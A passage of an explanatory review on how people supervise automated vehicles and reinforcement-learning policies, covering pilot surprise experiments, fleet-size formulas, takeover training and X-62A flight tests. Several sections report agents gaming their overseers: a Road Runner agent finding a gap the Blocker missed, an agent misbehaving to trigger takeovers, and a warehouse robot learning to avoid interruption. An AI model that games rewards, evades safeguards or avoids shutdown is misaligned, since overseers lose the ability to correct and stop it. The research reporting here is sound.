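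Landman and colleagues tested this with 20 airline pilots who averaged about 7,000 flight hours. The pilots first practised recovering from eight dangerous situations, four of them stalls, in which the wings lose much of their lift. They repeated the last stall until they got it right. Each pilot then faced the same new stall under two conditions, in an order that varied between pilots. In one, they knew it would happen when they passed a landmark. In the other, they believed they were about to test an illusion of motion, and the experimenters asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles just as the stall began.

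Pilots had significantly more difficulty following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them. Their ratings and physical measurements showed that the deception increased surprise more than startle. Distraction may explain part of the difference, since the pilots were looking away from their instruments in only one version. Even so, they had practised the procedure shortly beforehand, which is far more preparation than most operators have when an automated vehicle fails.

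Landman's group later tested whether training could help. Some pilots practised control problems in a predictable order, while others practised varied, unpredictable ones. The second group coped better with a surprising problem afterwards. This suggests that trainers should vary exercises and conceal what is coming, which is easy to do in a simulator.

Pilots can also learn a routine for recovering their composure. *Recovery from startle and surprise* surveyed 239 airline pilots about one such routine, the "Reset Method", which they use on real flights. They felt it improved their mental preparedness and reduced stress. The survey measured the pilots' opinions of the method, so it can't show whether they flew better because of it.

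### Which skills fade

A surprised operator who takes over also needs the skill to operate the vehicle. Bainbridge expected manual skills to fade without practice, but a 2014 experiment by Casner and colleagues suggests that thinking skills are more vulnerable. They had airline pilots fly a 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised these skills. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more often while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

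These pilots had learned to fly by hand long before they supervised a computer. The result is therefore little reassurance about future remote operators, or about car owners who use automation from their first year of driving, because they may have no manual skill to retain.

### What carries over to a learned controller

Nobody in these experiments and surveys was supervising an RL policy, so applying the results to one is an inference. Two points support it: none of Woods and Sarter's three conditions requires the automation to have modes, and a policy with no added display meets all three. During an X-62A flight, a learned agent made an unexpected negative-g manoeuvre.

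A policy with no modes removes the hazard of entering the right number in the wrong mode. But developers usually surround a policy with ordinary software that does have modes. The policy, a backup program or the operator may control the vehicle, and a run-time assurance program can switch control between them without the operator's approval. An operator who misses the switch is in much the same position as a pilot who misses an uncommanded mode change.

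Predicting a policy is probably harder than predicting a flight management system. Sarter and Woods recommended teaching pilots how the whole system fits together, so that they could reason about unfamiliar situations. An instructor can explain why an old cruise altitude stops a descent, but the operator of a policy may have only examples of its behaviour to learn from. Experience may teach the operator what the policy does in common situations, but the 737 pilots show how easily people can go hundreds of hours without learning what happens in rare ones.

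Some evidence from conventional automation directly supports the concern about updates. During Sarter and Woods's survey, the airline was using three slightly different versions of the flight management software. Pilots submitted 54 reports of data entry problems, many caused by using a format that worked in one version but not another. Some of these mistakes contributed to altitude violations. The computer displayed "Invalid Entry" when it rejected a command, but a retrained policy gives no such warning.

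A display of the controller's plan, like Tesla's, can partly answer Wiener's question about what the automation will do next. Woods and Sarter recommend that displays also show when automation is having difficulty or nearing its limits. An engineer might try to do this with the critic, the network that estimates future reward during training, by warning the operator when its estimate drops. But the critic learned from the same experience as the policy, so its estimate could stay wrongly high in the unfamiliar conditions where the policy fails.

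"Why did it do that?" is the hardest question. The crew that failed to descend could eventually trace the problem to one number. With a neural network, engineers can estimate which parts of a camera image most affected the steering, but a driver can't easily use that to predict how the car will steer through the next bend. A display could also give a plausible but wrong reason, which might be more dangerous than giving none because it would encourage the driver to rely on a false prediction.

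Operators of a learned controller may also have fewer ways to respond to a surprise. Pilots who were confused by the flight computer often switched to simpler autopilot modes, in which they set a heading or altitude directly. This gave them more control without making them fly by hand. Many learned controllers only let the operator leave the policy on or take over completely. Woods and Sarter criticise this arrangement because the person loses all help at the most difficult moment. Developers could provide an intermediate mode, such as a conventional controller that holds the vehicle steady while the operator works out what is happening.

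Researchers can measure how well operators predict a policy by asking them, just before it acts, what it will do, and repeating the test after each update. Sarter and Woods similarly asked their 20 pilots which mode indications would appear during take-off. Although the pilots had a manual, only five correctly named the two that mattered.

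## Experiments on one person supervising several vehicles

The pilots in those studies each had to understand only one aircraft. A fleet supervisor oversees several vehicles but can look closely at only one at a time, and another may get into difficulty while the supervisor is still working out what the first one did. Researchers have used a simple formula to estimate how many vehicles one person can handle, and have tested people in simulators. Most of these experiments used conventional or scripted automation.

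### A formula for fleet size

Neglect time is how long a vehicle performs acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to restore acceptable performance. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich used these two quantities to estimate fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once.

Suppose a vehicle runs for 300 seconds before it needs help, and the supervisor then spends 30 seconds on it. Each cycle lasts 330 seconds and keeps the supervisor busy for one-eleventh of that time. If the vehicles need help in perfect rotation, one person can therefore handle 11 of them. In general,

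vehicles per person = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* described how to measure fan-out in practice. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) used the related idea of neglect tolerance to study how a robot's autonomy and interface together affect how many robots one person can manage.

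Neglect time can vary for the same vehicle. Olsen and Goodrich point out that engineers can lengthen it just by slowing a robot down, and that people who distrust a robot step in sooner. Engineers would also have to measure it again after each update to a learned controller.

The estimate of 11 assumes that the supervisor is busy every second and that each vehicle gets help the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added wait time, which is how long a vehicle in need of help waits before the supervisor attends to it:

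vehicles per person = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1.

With an average wait of 20 seconds, the estimate falls to 300/50 + 1 = 7 vehicles.

This correction treats waiting as time the supervisor has lost. That makes sense if the supervisor hasn't noticed the problem, but less if the vehicle is waiting because the supervisor is busy with another. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit rather than a prediction.

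Vehicles also wait longer in larger fleets. If neglect and interaction times vary randomly around the averages above, as queueing models usually assume, a vehicle waits about 25 seconds on average in a fleet of seven and 64 seconds in a fleet of eleven. A fleet of seven is therefore roughly consistent with a 20-second wait, but a fleet of eleven is far too large.

### When many vehicles need help at once

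These averages apply when vehicles get into difficulty independently. A power cut that darkens traffic lights, like the one that stalled robotaxis in San Francisco, can make many vehicles request help at once. If all seven vehicles request help at once and each takes 30 seconds, the supervisor reaches the second after 30 seconds, the third after 60 and the last after 180. With N vehicles, the last one waits (N − 1) × interaction time, and the average wait is half that.

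Seven vehicles would make about 570 requests in an eight-hour shift, so one power cut would raise the average wait over the shift by less than a second. But a car that blocks a junction for three minutes can hold up an ambulance. To reach all seven vehicles within a minute, the company would need three supervisors during the power cut, although one can usually keep up the rest of the time. A shared learned policy can also leave many vehicles stuck at once.

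In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) tested how people handle simultaneous requests. Their 23 participants had 120 seconds to guide between one and four simulated cars through road works, which leaves 30 seconds per car when there are four. In pilot tests, four requests had already proved highly demanding. From the main experiment, the team concluded that people can handle several requests at once but perform worse when they do.

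Participants resolved the fewest requests with the interface that made them draw a path by dragging the mouse. They preferred to choose from paths the software suggested, which took as few as three inputs per car instead of ten. Choosing a path this way can shorten interaction time considerably, provided one of the suggestions works. The experiment did not include data link delays, which would make the job harder.

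Queues can become long even when a supervisor still has some free time. Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, modelled one remote pilot's radio calls for air taxis flying between San Jose and San Francisco. In their model, the average wait before a call is

s × ρ / (1 − ρ),

where s is the average length of a call and ρ is the share of time the pilot is busy. With 4 aircraft, the pilot was busy 28% of the time and calls waited 5.8 seconds on average. With 12, the pilot was busy 80% of the time and calls waited 56 seconds, so three times as many aircraft led to nearly ten times the wait. In one simulated half-hour with 12 aircraft, the pilot was on the radio for eleven and a half minutes without a break.

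Saephan and Sadler cite earlier research suggesting that operators perform worse when they are busy less than 40% or more than 70% of the time. In their model, a pilot with 6 to 10 aircraft stays within this range, though they caution that the best range may depend on the job. Busy time can also be misleading. In the runs they plotted, the least busy pilots often had longer queues than pilots in more typical runs, because the calls came in clusters.

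### How people performed with several aircraft or ships

Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula with 12 people, most of whom had military or piloting experience. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. The drones flew themselves. The participants changed the drones' plans when something unexpected happened and, in most versions of the experiment, gave the commands to arm and fire.

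Drones waited longest when participants didn't notice that they needed attention. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for working out and giving instructions and 35 seconds for queueing. Some participants forgot to attack a target and left the drone circling, and some let a drone fly into a danger zone. Including the waits lowered the estimate of how many drones one person could supervise by 36 to 67%, depending on the automation. The reduction was smallest when the software armed and fired weapons by itself unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, so the comparison between versions is weak. But failing to notice that a drone needed attention caused most of the waiting under both light and heavy workloads.

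In an earlier NASA experiment that Saephan and Sadler summarise, 12 licensed pilots handled radio calls for 4 or 12 simulated air taxis. With 12, they rated their workload near the top of the scale. They often used the wrong call sign or radio frequency with both 4 and 12 aircraft.

By contrast, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, found that fleet size made almost no difference to workload. Six pilots who supervise delivery drones for the company Wing each completed two one-hour simulations, the first with about 27 to 31 drones in the air and the second with about 76. The team estimated workload from heart rate, eye movements, voice and other measurements, on a scale where 60 out of 100 means overload. The average was about 29 with every fleet. The team's computer model had put workload at 78 for the smaller fleets and 92 for the larger one, even though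 workload in the model rises only with the logarithm of the number of drones.

The pilots also answered more than 92% of questions about the situation correctly. They did worst when the weather report on one screen changed, without an alarm, to conditions in which they should have paused deliveries. They knew roughly when to expect an update, but about two minutes after the change in the first simulation, four of the six hadn't noticed or acted on it, and three still hadn't after more than five minutes.

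Adams and colleagues go too far in saying their results "debunk" the theory that pilots perform worse with more drones. Every pilot supervised the larger fleet second, after an hour of practice, so learning could have hidden some harm. The drones also needed very little from the pilots, who could only pause operations or order a landing. Interaction time per drone was therefore close to zero, and the fan-out formula allows very large fleets at that level. Wing's involvement is another reason to repeat the study independently. Saephan and Sadler report a NASA working group's more cautious view, which suggests that workload depends on how many exceptions need a person rather than on the number of aircraft.

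Additional vehicles did affect performance in a ship simulator. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024), 32 gamers and navigators supervised either one or three vessels. They first took over after the automation detected a critical event, then had to detect one themselves. They had 20 or 60 seconds to act.

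Participants performed worse when they supervised three vessels, had less time, or lacked decision-support software. Neither gamers nor navigators did better overall, and watching for 30 minutes instead of 5 had only minor effects. The fan-out formula can't predict results like these because it has no term for a deadline. A supervisor may have plenty of free time on average and still be too slow when only 20 seconds are available.

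Companies have begun trying such arrangements with real ships. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that the remote operations centre Massterly has supervised three vessels at once, including the cargo ship Yara Birkeland.

### Several operators sharing a fleet

NASA researchers use the term "m:N operations" for m pilots who share responsibility for N aircraft. Sharing helps with random peaks in demand. If two supervisors each have seven of the vehicles in the example, a vehicle waits about 25 seconds on average. If they share all 14, and whoever is free takes the next request, the average wait falls to about 12 seconds. But if a power cut affects all 14, the last vehicle still waits 180 seconds. Supervisors who share a fleet will also often have to help a vehicle that a colleague dealt with last time.

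In *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation*, NASA's Garrett Sadler and colleagues examined whether automation can help operators manage their workload in drone deliveries. ASSURE (2021), a research centre that works for the FAA, ran separate experiments on "loosely coupled" tasks, in which drones work largely independently, and "tightly coupled" tasks, in which they must coordinate. The fan-out formula suits only loosely coupled tasks, because it assumes that helping one vehicle doesn't affect the others.

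Much of the recent work on larger aircraft also takes place in simulators. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* describes a simulation in which researchers measured response times, delays, situation awareness and workload. According to Unmanned Airspace, the simulation included air traffic controllers and a range of emergencies. Wisk, an air taxi developer, called the test a milestone, but that doesn't show how well the supervisors performed. Aerospace America reports that researchers at NASA's Langley centre flew five real drones at once with a separate supervisor for each, and used simulations to study one person watching several.

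### The cost of switching between vehicles

A supervisor who switches vehicles must first rebuild situation awareness, as a remote driver must when taking over. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing a robot, regaining context, planning, and giving the instruction. They think regaining context is probably the main limit on how many robots one person can supervise, however capable the robots are.

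Interaction time should include the time an operator takes to understand a vehicle's situation after switching to it, but researchers who time a person helping one familiar vehicle will miss most of this. Cummings and Mitchell could tell from mouse movements which drone a participant was working on, but not when the participant had understood its situation, so they couldn't measure switching time separately.

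If regaining context adds 15 seconds to each 30-second interaction in the example, the simple estimate falls from 11 vehicles to 7, and the estimate that includes waiting falls from 7 to 5. Saephan and Sadler's model assumes that pilots switch instantly, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. If each call took five seconds longer, a pilot with 12 aircraft would receive calls faster than they could finish them.

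### When and where people step in

Supervisors also differ in when they decide a vehicle needs help. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. In each tunnel, participants could intervene once by marking a point on the map for the robot to drive to.

The 11 novices stepped in earliest, often because the robot had stopped or was near an obstacle. The five experts gave it more time to recover and were better at directing it away from trouble. The robot explored more after help from experts or people with moderate experience than it did alone. Help from novices made no significant difference to how much it explored, though the novices were about as confident as the experts. In one tunnel, the robot did better without human help.

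These findings are tentative because only five experts took part. The statistical tests also treated each person's four attempts as if they came from different people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

Participants supervised only one robot, but needless interventions would do more harm in a fleet because they take attention away from other vehicles. Training supervisors to wait as the experts did would be risky on the road, though, because a car drifting out of its lane needs immediate correction, unlike a robot stuck against a tunnel wall. Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help.

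### Directing the supervisor's attention

Software can help a supervisor choose which vehicle to look at, but Olsen and Goodrich describe problems with this. If the software shows each robot in turn, an urgent problem may have to wait. If it ranks robots by lack of progress, it may keep sending the supervisor back to one with a broken wheel. Supervisors may also take longer to understand a robot's situation if they don't know why the software selected it.

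One of the aids in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment seems to have backfired. It highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. Participants became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of drones that needed their attention.

Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, propose using RL to decide which readings to highlight. In their simulation, a supervisor watches four drones with eight readings each. A model of human gaze predicts where the supervisor will look next, and the simulated supervisor then knows the current value of that reading. At each step, the RL agent receives the reward

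−(sum of weight × |actual value − value the supervisor believes|) − 500 × number of highlights.

The weights reflect importance, so a mistaken belief about whether a rotor works counts far more than one about the distance to the destination. The penalty for each highlight discourages the agent from highlighting too much. In one example, the agent highlighted a rotor that had started working again, then removed the highlight once the simulated supervisor had looked at it.

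Klößner and colleagues haven't tested the agent with real users, and even in simulation it sometimes failed to highlight critical situations. The assumption that looking at a reading means knowing its value is also doubtful, given the Boeing 747 pilots who looked at the wrong mode and did nothing. Using a learned policy to choose alarms also gives the supervisor another system whose mistakes are hard to predict.

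### Failures that no vehicle reports

The fan-out formula works best when vehicles report their own problems. If a learned policy has no separate detector, the supervisor has to find its failures by looking. Suppose a supervisor looks at each of 11 cars in turn for five seconds. Each car then goes unwatched for 50 seconds at a time and, at 20 m/s, travels a kilometre. With three cars, the gap is still 10 seconds, or 200 metres.

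At ordinary road speeds, therefore, giving each person fewer cars can't make up for missing detectors. The same routine could work well for slower problems, such as a balloon drifting off station.

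## User studies in which people supervised a learned policy

Some researchers have asked people to supervise a learned policy instead of conventional automation, mostly in simulators and often while the policy was still training. Many wanted to improve the policy, so they measured how well it learned and reported little about the person supervising it.

### Critical states

No one supervising a policy can learn what it would do in every situation. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), Huang, Bhatia and colleagues proposed showing people only the critical states, the situations where the choice of action matters most. For example, a car is in a critical state when the car ahead brakes hard, because only a few actions are safe, whereas on an empty motorway it can drift slightly left or right without consequence.

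To find these states, they used the action values Q(s, a) that some RL methods learn during training. A state s is critical if

max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t,

where the maximum and the mean cover all available actions and t is a threshold that the researchers choose. Suppose a car can steer left, hold its course or steer right. On an empty road the policy might value these actions at 10, 10 and 9.7, so the best is only 0.1 above the average. Behind a braking car the values might be 10, 2 and 0, and the gap is 6.

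For their main experiment, Huang and colleagues trained two policies to steer a car past slower traffic in a simple motorway simulator, one for 10,000 rounds and the other for 3,000. The policies crashed at similar rates, about once every 700 and 640 steps respectively, but the second failed in some simple situations that the first could handle. Sixty online participants saw both policies in action. Some saw how each policy acted in ten of its critical states, some saw how it acted in random states, and some watched it drive for a minute. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine traffic situations.

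Only the participants who had seen critical states chose to take over significantly more from the worse policy than from the better one. Watching for a minute, which is closer to how a new operator usually gets to know a controller, didn't have this effect. But participants who had seen critical states were also less inclined than the others to take over from either policy. Some of their extra trust in the worse policy may have been misplaced.

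An earlier study with 72 people used the video game Pong. The researchers constructed sets of critical states, some containing a deliberate error. When a set showed the policy making a wrong move, participants trusted the policy much less. They reacted far less when a set left out a critical situation, although such a gap suggests that the policy hasn't learned that the situation is dangerous. Almost half took over in a critical situation even when they had seen the policy act correctly in a similar one. In a vehicle, this would lead to many needless interventions.

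The weak reaction to gaps is a problem for road use. Huang and colleagues give the example of a car that treats a pedestrian on a crosswalk as critical but not one crossing elsewhere. To spot this, a passenger has to notice that a handful of pictures includes no pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

The participants judged still images, had no time limit and hadn't been monitoring for a long time beforehand. They also never took control, so the experiments can't show whether they would have acted in time in moving traffic. Like a warning based on the critic, the choice of critical states may be wrong in the same situations where the policy is wrong. Still, a developer could easily produce ten such examples after every update, which would give operators more information than release notes.

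### Blocking mistakes during training

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues examined how much human labour it takes to stop a learning agent from ever making a serious mistake. A person watched an RL agent play Atari video games and blocked any action that would cause a catastrophe as the researchers had defined it, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. The software substituted a safe action and penalised the agent. After 4.5 hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over the supervision.

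The conditions were favourable because two of the authors watched the agents themselves, the games ran slowly enough for them to react, and a last-moment action could avert any catastrophe. The agents caused no catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the death rate fell by a factor of 50 but not to zero.

An early version of the Blocker failed badly in Road Runner. An agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level than by playing the second. The Blocker prevented this for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to move along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for its pursuer to kill it. The Blocker presumably missed this because the position looked unlike the others. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. An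 agent that keeps exploring will tend to find similar gaps in any safeguard, including a human supervisor.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the labour as

watching time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took about 4.4 hours of watching (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per example × 120 examples). Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, however, it attempted one only about every 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples would take 110 days of continuous watching. For a driving policy that produced one dangerous moment every 100 hours, it would take 12,000 hours, and roads contain many more kinds of danger than Pong does.

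Someone also has to keep watching after the agent seems to have learned. When the researchers penalised catastrophes without blocking them, the agents never stopped causing them. In Pong, the researchers traced this to the agent gradually forgetting what it had learned about dangers it rarely met. A controller with fixed weights can't forget in this way, but retraining could bring back an old mistake that its operators no longer expect.

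### Takeovers as training data

A driver who takes over can show the policy what to do, whereas blocking an action teaches it only that the action was bad. An older method, DAgger, switched control between person and network at random, which can feel like a lag in the controls and make people overcorrect. In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the driver took over whenever the driving looked unsafe and kept control until choosing to hand it back. The method added only the driver's actions during these recoveries to the training data, so the policy learned from recoveries from situations it had caused.

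Kelly and colleagues trained an imitation learner rather than an RL agent. They tested it on a real car among simulated parked cars, with a safety driver on board and a second person providing corrections. The policy trained with these corrections had no collisions and never left the road, while a policy trained only on demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times. They caution that they had too little data from the car for firm conclusions, and that the method doesn't suit tasks where a person can't quickly recognise danger and react to it.

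Later researchers brought the idea to RL. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that needs no reward. When a person takes over, the training program moves the value of the person's action towards +1 and the value of the action the policy proposed towards −1. For other moments, it moves Q(s, a) towards γ max Q(s′, a′), so actions that lead to high-value states gain value too. People trained policies this way in several simulators and in the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

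Peng and colleagues treat a moment without a takeover as a sign that the person approves. This is a strong assumption, because it would mean that the Volvo drivers who watched their car head for a rubbish bag and waited for it to react approved of what it was doing.

In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an extension of this method to train a real vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University. Takeovers were frequent for the first 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes, and then became rarer. They became more frequent again at around 50,000 steps, when the researchers introduced pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. By 80,000 steps, a little over two hours in, the vehicle could complete the route without help. It also drove a second campus route. Li and colleagues describe these successful drives but give no failure rate.

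In the simulator tests, a person controlled the car for about 30% of the 50,000 training steps, and the trained policy reached its destination in 83% of tests. Ordinary RL agents reached their destination in 44 to 77% of tests after a million training steps. They had thousands of collisions during training, compared with about 32 for the supervised policy. This is good evidence that human supervision makes training faster and safer. But the trained policy still fails on about one trip in six, so someone must watch it constantly.

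How people take over may also affect what a policy learns. In *HAIM-DRL* (2024), one participant trained simulated cars, and frequent short takeovers worked better than a few long ones. One participant is weak evidence, but if the result holds, good trainers could need different habits from good supervisors, since the experts who supervised a tunnel robot did well by giving it time to recover.

Some studies of human intervention have no human participants. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) reports driving experiments that used trained networks in place of people, because human trials take a long time and their results vary a lot. This is a reasonable way to compare training methods, but someone designing an operator's job needs to know how people differ.

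| Study | What it supervised | Who supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | RL policies for Pong and simulated driving | 132 online participants, judging images |
| Saunders and colleagues | RL agents in Atari games | Two of the authors, then a network |
| Kelly and colleagues | Imitation learner, in simulation and on a real car | A human driver |
| Peng and colleagues | RL policies in simulators and games | Human participants |
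| *HAIM-DRL* | RL policy in simulated driving | One participant in the comparison of takeover styles |
| Li and colleagues | RL policy, in simulation and on a campus vehicle | People, number not given |
| *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning* | Imitation learner in simulated driving | Trained networks |

### When takeovers teach the wrong lesson

Rewarding or penalizing takeovers can distort what an agent learns. Peng and colleagues first tried a simpler method that gave the agent a reward of 1 for every step a person controlled. The agent learned to misbehave constantly so that people would always take over. *HAIM-DRL* reports that when each takeover carried the same fixed penalty, the car learned to stay where it started.

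*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, and it earns nothing. A trip outside is then worth about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. This is undesirable because the outdoor work is more important.

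They call an agent safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Such an agent has no reason either to avoid interruptions or to seek them. To achieve this, the designers make an interruption override the agent's action, so that it isn't part of the task. The learning rule must then ignore the override. Two standard rules differ only in the value towards which they move Q(s, a):

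Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually comes next.

If a person forces the robot to stop after it goes outside, Sarsa counts the stop as a consequence of going outside and lowers its estimate of that action's value. Q-learning calculates its estimate as if the best available action comes next, so the stop doesn't lower it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and say that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) says that policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and are common in deep RL, also need to be modified to be safely interruptible.

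The conditions of the proof are hard to meet in a vehicle. There must be a finite number of situations, and the agent must keep trying every action in each of them. To allow this, the operator's interrupt button must sometimes have no effect, although the chance that it works rises towards certainty over time. No safety driver would accept a brake that worked this way, so the result is more useful as a guide to choosing a learning rule than as a guarantee for a real car.

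Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have already specified the right reward, so an interruption isn't evidence of how well the agent is doing. The 2018 lane-keeping car was supposed to learn to avoid takeovers, which assumes that a takeover is evidence of poor driving. Either assumption can be right for the same vehicle, depending on why the operator took over. The policy should change if the car was drifting off the road, but not if the driver's shift had ended. Training software can't distinguish these cases unless the operator records a reason.

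Interruptibility is also a current principle for AI agents in general. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that people be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions through mechanisms that the agent can't tamper with. A brake that works independently of the policy meets part of this recommendation, but such a brake doesn't prevent the bias in the warehouse example, where the shutdown worked every time.

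### Explanations and uncertainty displays

Kelly and colleagues also measured the policy's uncertainty, which they call doubt, by training several networks on the same task and calculating how much the networks' outputs disagreed. They recorded the doubt each time the driver took over, then averaged the last quarter of these readings to set a threshold.

In simulation, Kelly and colleagues started the car close to obstacles. It collided about once every 130 metres when it started with doubt above the threshold, and about once every 1,650 metres when it started with doubt below it. Doubt therefore helped predict collisions, but an operator would still need to stay alert when it was low. The threshold also depends on when the driver takes over. If doubt rises as a situation gets worse, a driver who habitually takes over late will set the threshold too high, and warnings based on it will also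 come late. Kelly and colleagues didn't test showing doubt to operators, but suggested using it to hand control automatically to a more cautious controller.

Well-chosen alerts can improve people's decisions about automated cars. In an experiment in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025), software predicted how participants would respond to the car's suggestions and used the predictions to decide when to intervene. With this software, participants made the correct decision more often. One participant said that continuous beeping had made them indifferent to the alerts. Participants had only three minutes to get used to the system, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would last for months.

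Huang and colleagues found that showing participants critical states changed where they said they would take over, while the difference in their stated trust between the two policies was not statistically significant. This is encouraging because a common worry is that explanations make people say they trust a system without improving what they do. The study did not measure when people would take over. To test that, researchers would have to let a policy fail without warning in moving traffic and compare how early people acted with and without the explanation.

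Reading an explanation also takes time, and would use up much of the 1.57 seconds the driver had to react in the earlier braking example. Explanations are probably more useful before a drive, when the operator decides where to be careful, or afterwards, when the operator tries to understand a surprise.

### A second model that decides when to intervene

If people can't watch for long enough, a second learned model might detect when the policy needs help. The Blocker was an early example, and *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning* describes a newer one that signals a supervisor to take over. Early in training, it did so only near traffic cones and roadblocks, whereas an older method often did so on straight, empty roads. The supervisors were neural networks, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person could respond in time.

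Other systems change the policy's action themselves. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, combine three warning signs r₁, r₂ and r₃, each between 0 and 1, into a risk score:

risk = 1 − (1 − 0.3r₁)(1 − 0.4r₂)(1 − 0.3r₃).

Here r₁ measures how far the car strays from its intended curve, r₂ how soon it could collide, and r₃ how unusual the car's laser distance readings are. When the score exceeds 0.3, the software blends the policy's action with a safer one, such as braking harder. A person can still override the blended action.

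In ordinary simulated driving, this system reached its destination in 85% of tests, the same as the *HAIM-DRL* method. When the researchers injected false steering and acceleration commands, it needed a takeover in 37% of drives, compared with 74% for *HAIM-DRL*, and crashed or left the road in 34%, compared with 65%. Wasif and colleagues don't say whether a real person made the takeovers, and they leave tests of operators' workload to future work.

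The formula is weak in unfamiliar conditions because, if r₁ and r₂ are zero, even the strangest possible sensor reading raises the score only to 0.3, which isn't above the threshold. Blending could also confuse an operator, because the car does something between what the policy and the safety software chose, and experience with either one does little to help the operator predict the result.

Comparisons between such systems need caution. In the MetaDrive simulator, HG-DAgger reached its destination in 30% of the tests run by Li and colleagues, but in only 4% of those reported by Wasif and colleagues. This gap is larger than most of the improvements reported in these papers, though differences in the test scenarios or in the people providing the corrections might explain it.

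The largest reduction in human work comes from a study of a robot arm. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a second agent alongside an RL policy on five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. The second agent chooses whether to leave the policy in control, guide the arm back towards a successful demonstration or run a program of ready-made movements. It receives a reward when the task succeeds and a small penalty for helping. It also withholds help at regular intervals to check what the policy can do alone.

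The human intervention rate was 0.77%, compared with 54% for the method in which an operator decided when to step in and 14% for the best automated alternative. The success rate averaged about 90%, compared with 84% for the operator-run method. These training results are impressive, but the intervention rate measures how often a person acted, not how long someone had to watch, and Lin and colleagues keep human takeover as a safety backup. Withholding help to test the policy would also be much riskier in traffic than at a workbench.

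A second model helps most if it fails in different situations from the policy, which is less likely if both have trained on the same experience. The person supervising them then has to catch the failures that both models missed.

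## Flight tests of reinforcement learning agents with safety pilots on board

Safety pilots have supervised learned agents in fighter jets, where failing to notice a malfunction could kill them. Much of the published evidence comes from the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Engineers can program it to handle like other aircraft, which also makes it suitable for testing unproven controllers.

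DARPA, the US defence research agency, used the jet for its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (DARPA, 2023) reports that agents from four developers first flew it in December 2022. One of the developers was Shield AI, whose *Autonomy for the World* describes training agents with RL through millions of simulated dogfights a day. Reports on some later tests mention only "AI agents", so it is less certain how those agents were trained.

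### One sortie in the X-62A

In 2025, students at the school worked with Lockheed Martin on Have Remy, a project that trained agents to evade missiles. For a flight described in Aerospace America, the students loaded several agents onto a tablet and connected it to the jet. A crew of two took off manually, chose an agent and a scenario, and pressed "go" on the tablet. The agent then took control and manoeuvred to escape a simulated missile.

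The crew watched until the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit. They then took over and either set up another run or landed the jet. The agent never flew a whole sortie, and the crew always knew when it was about to start. Watching for only one missile engagement at a time also avoids most of the vigilance decrement.

Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents and tested them in increasingly realistic simulators. Before the live flights, students sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the agents perform the manoeuvres they expected to see in the air. At least five agents then flew the real jet in about half a dozen flights.

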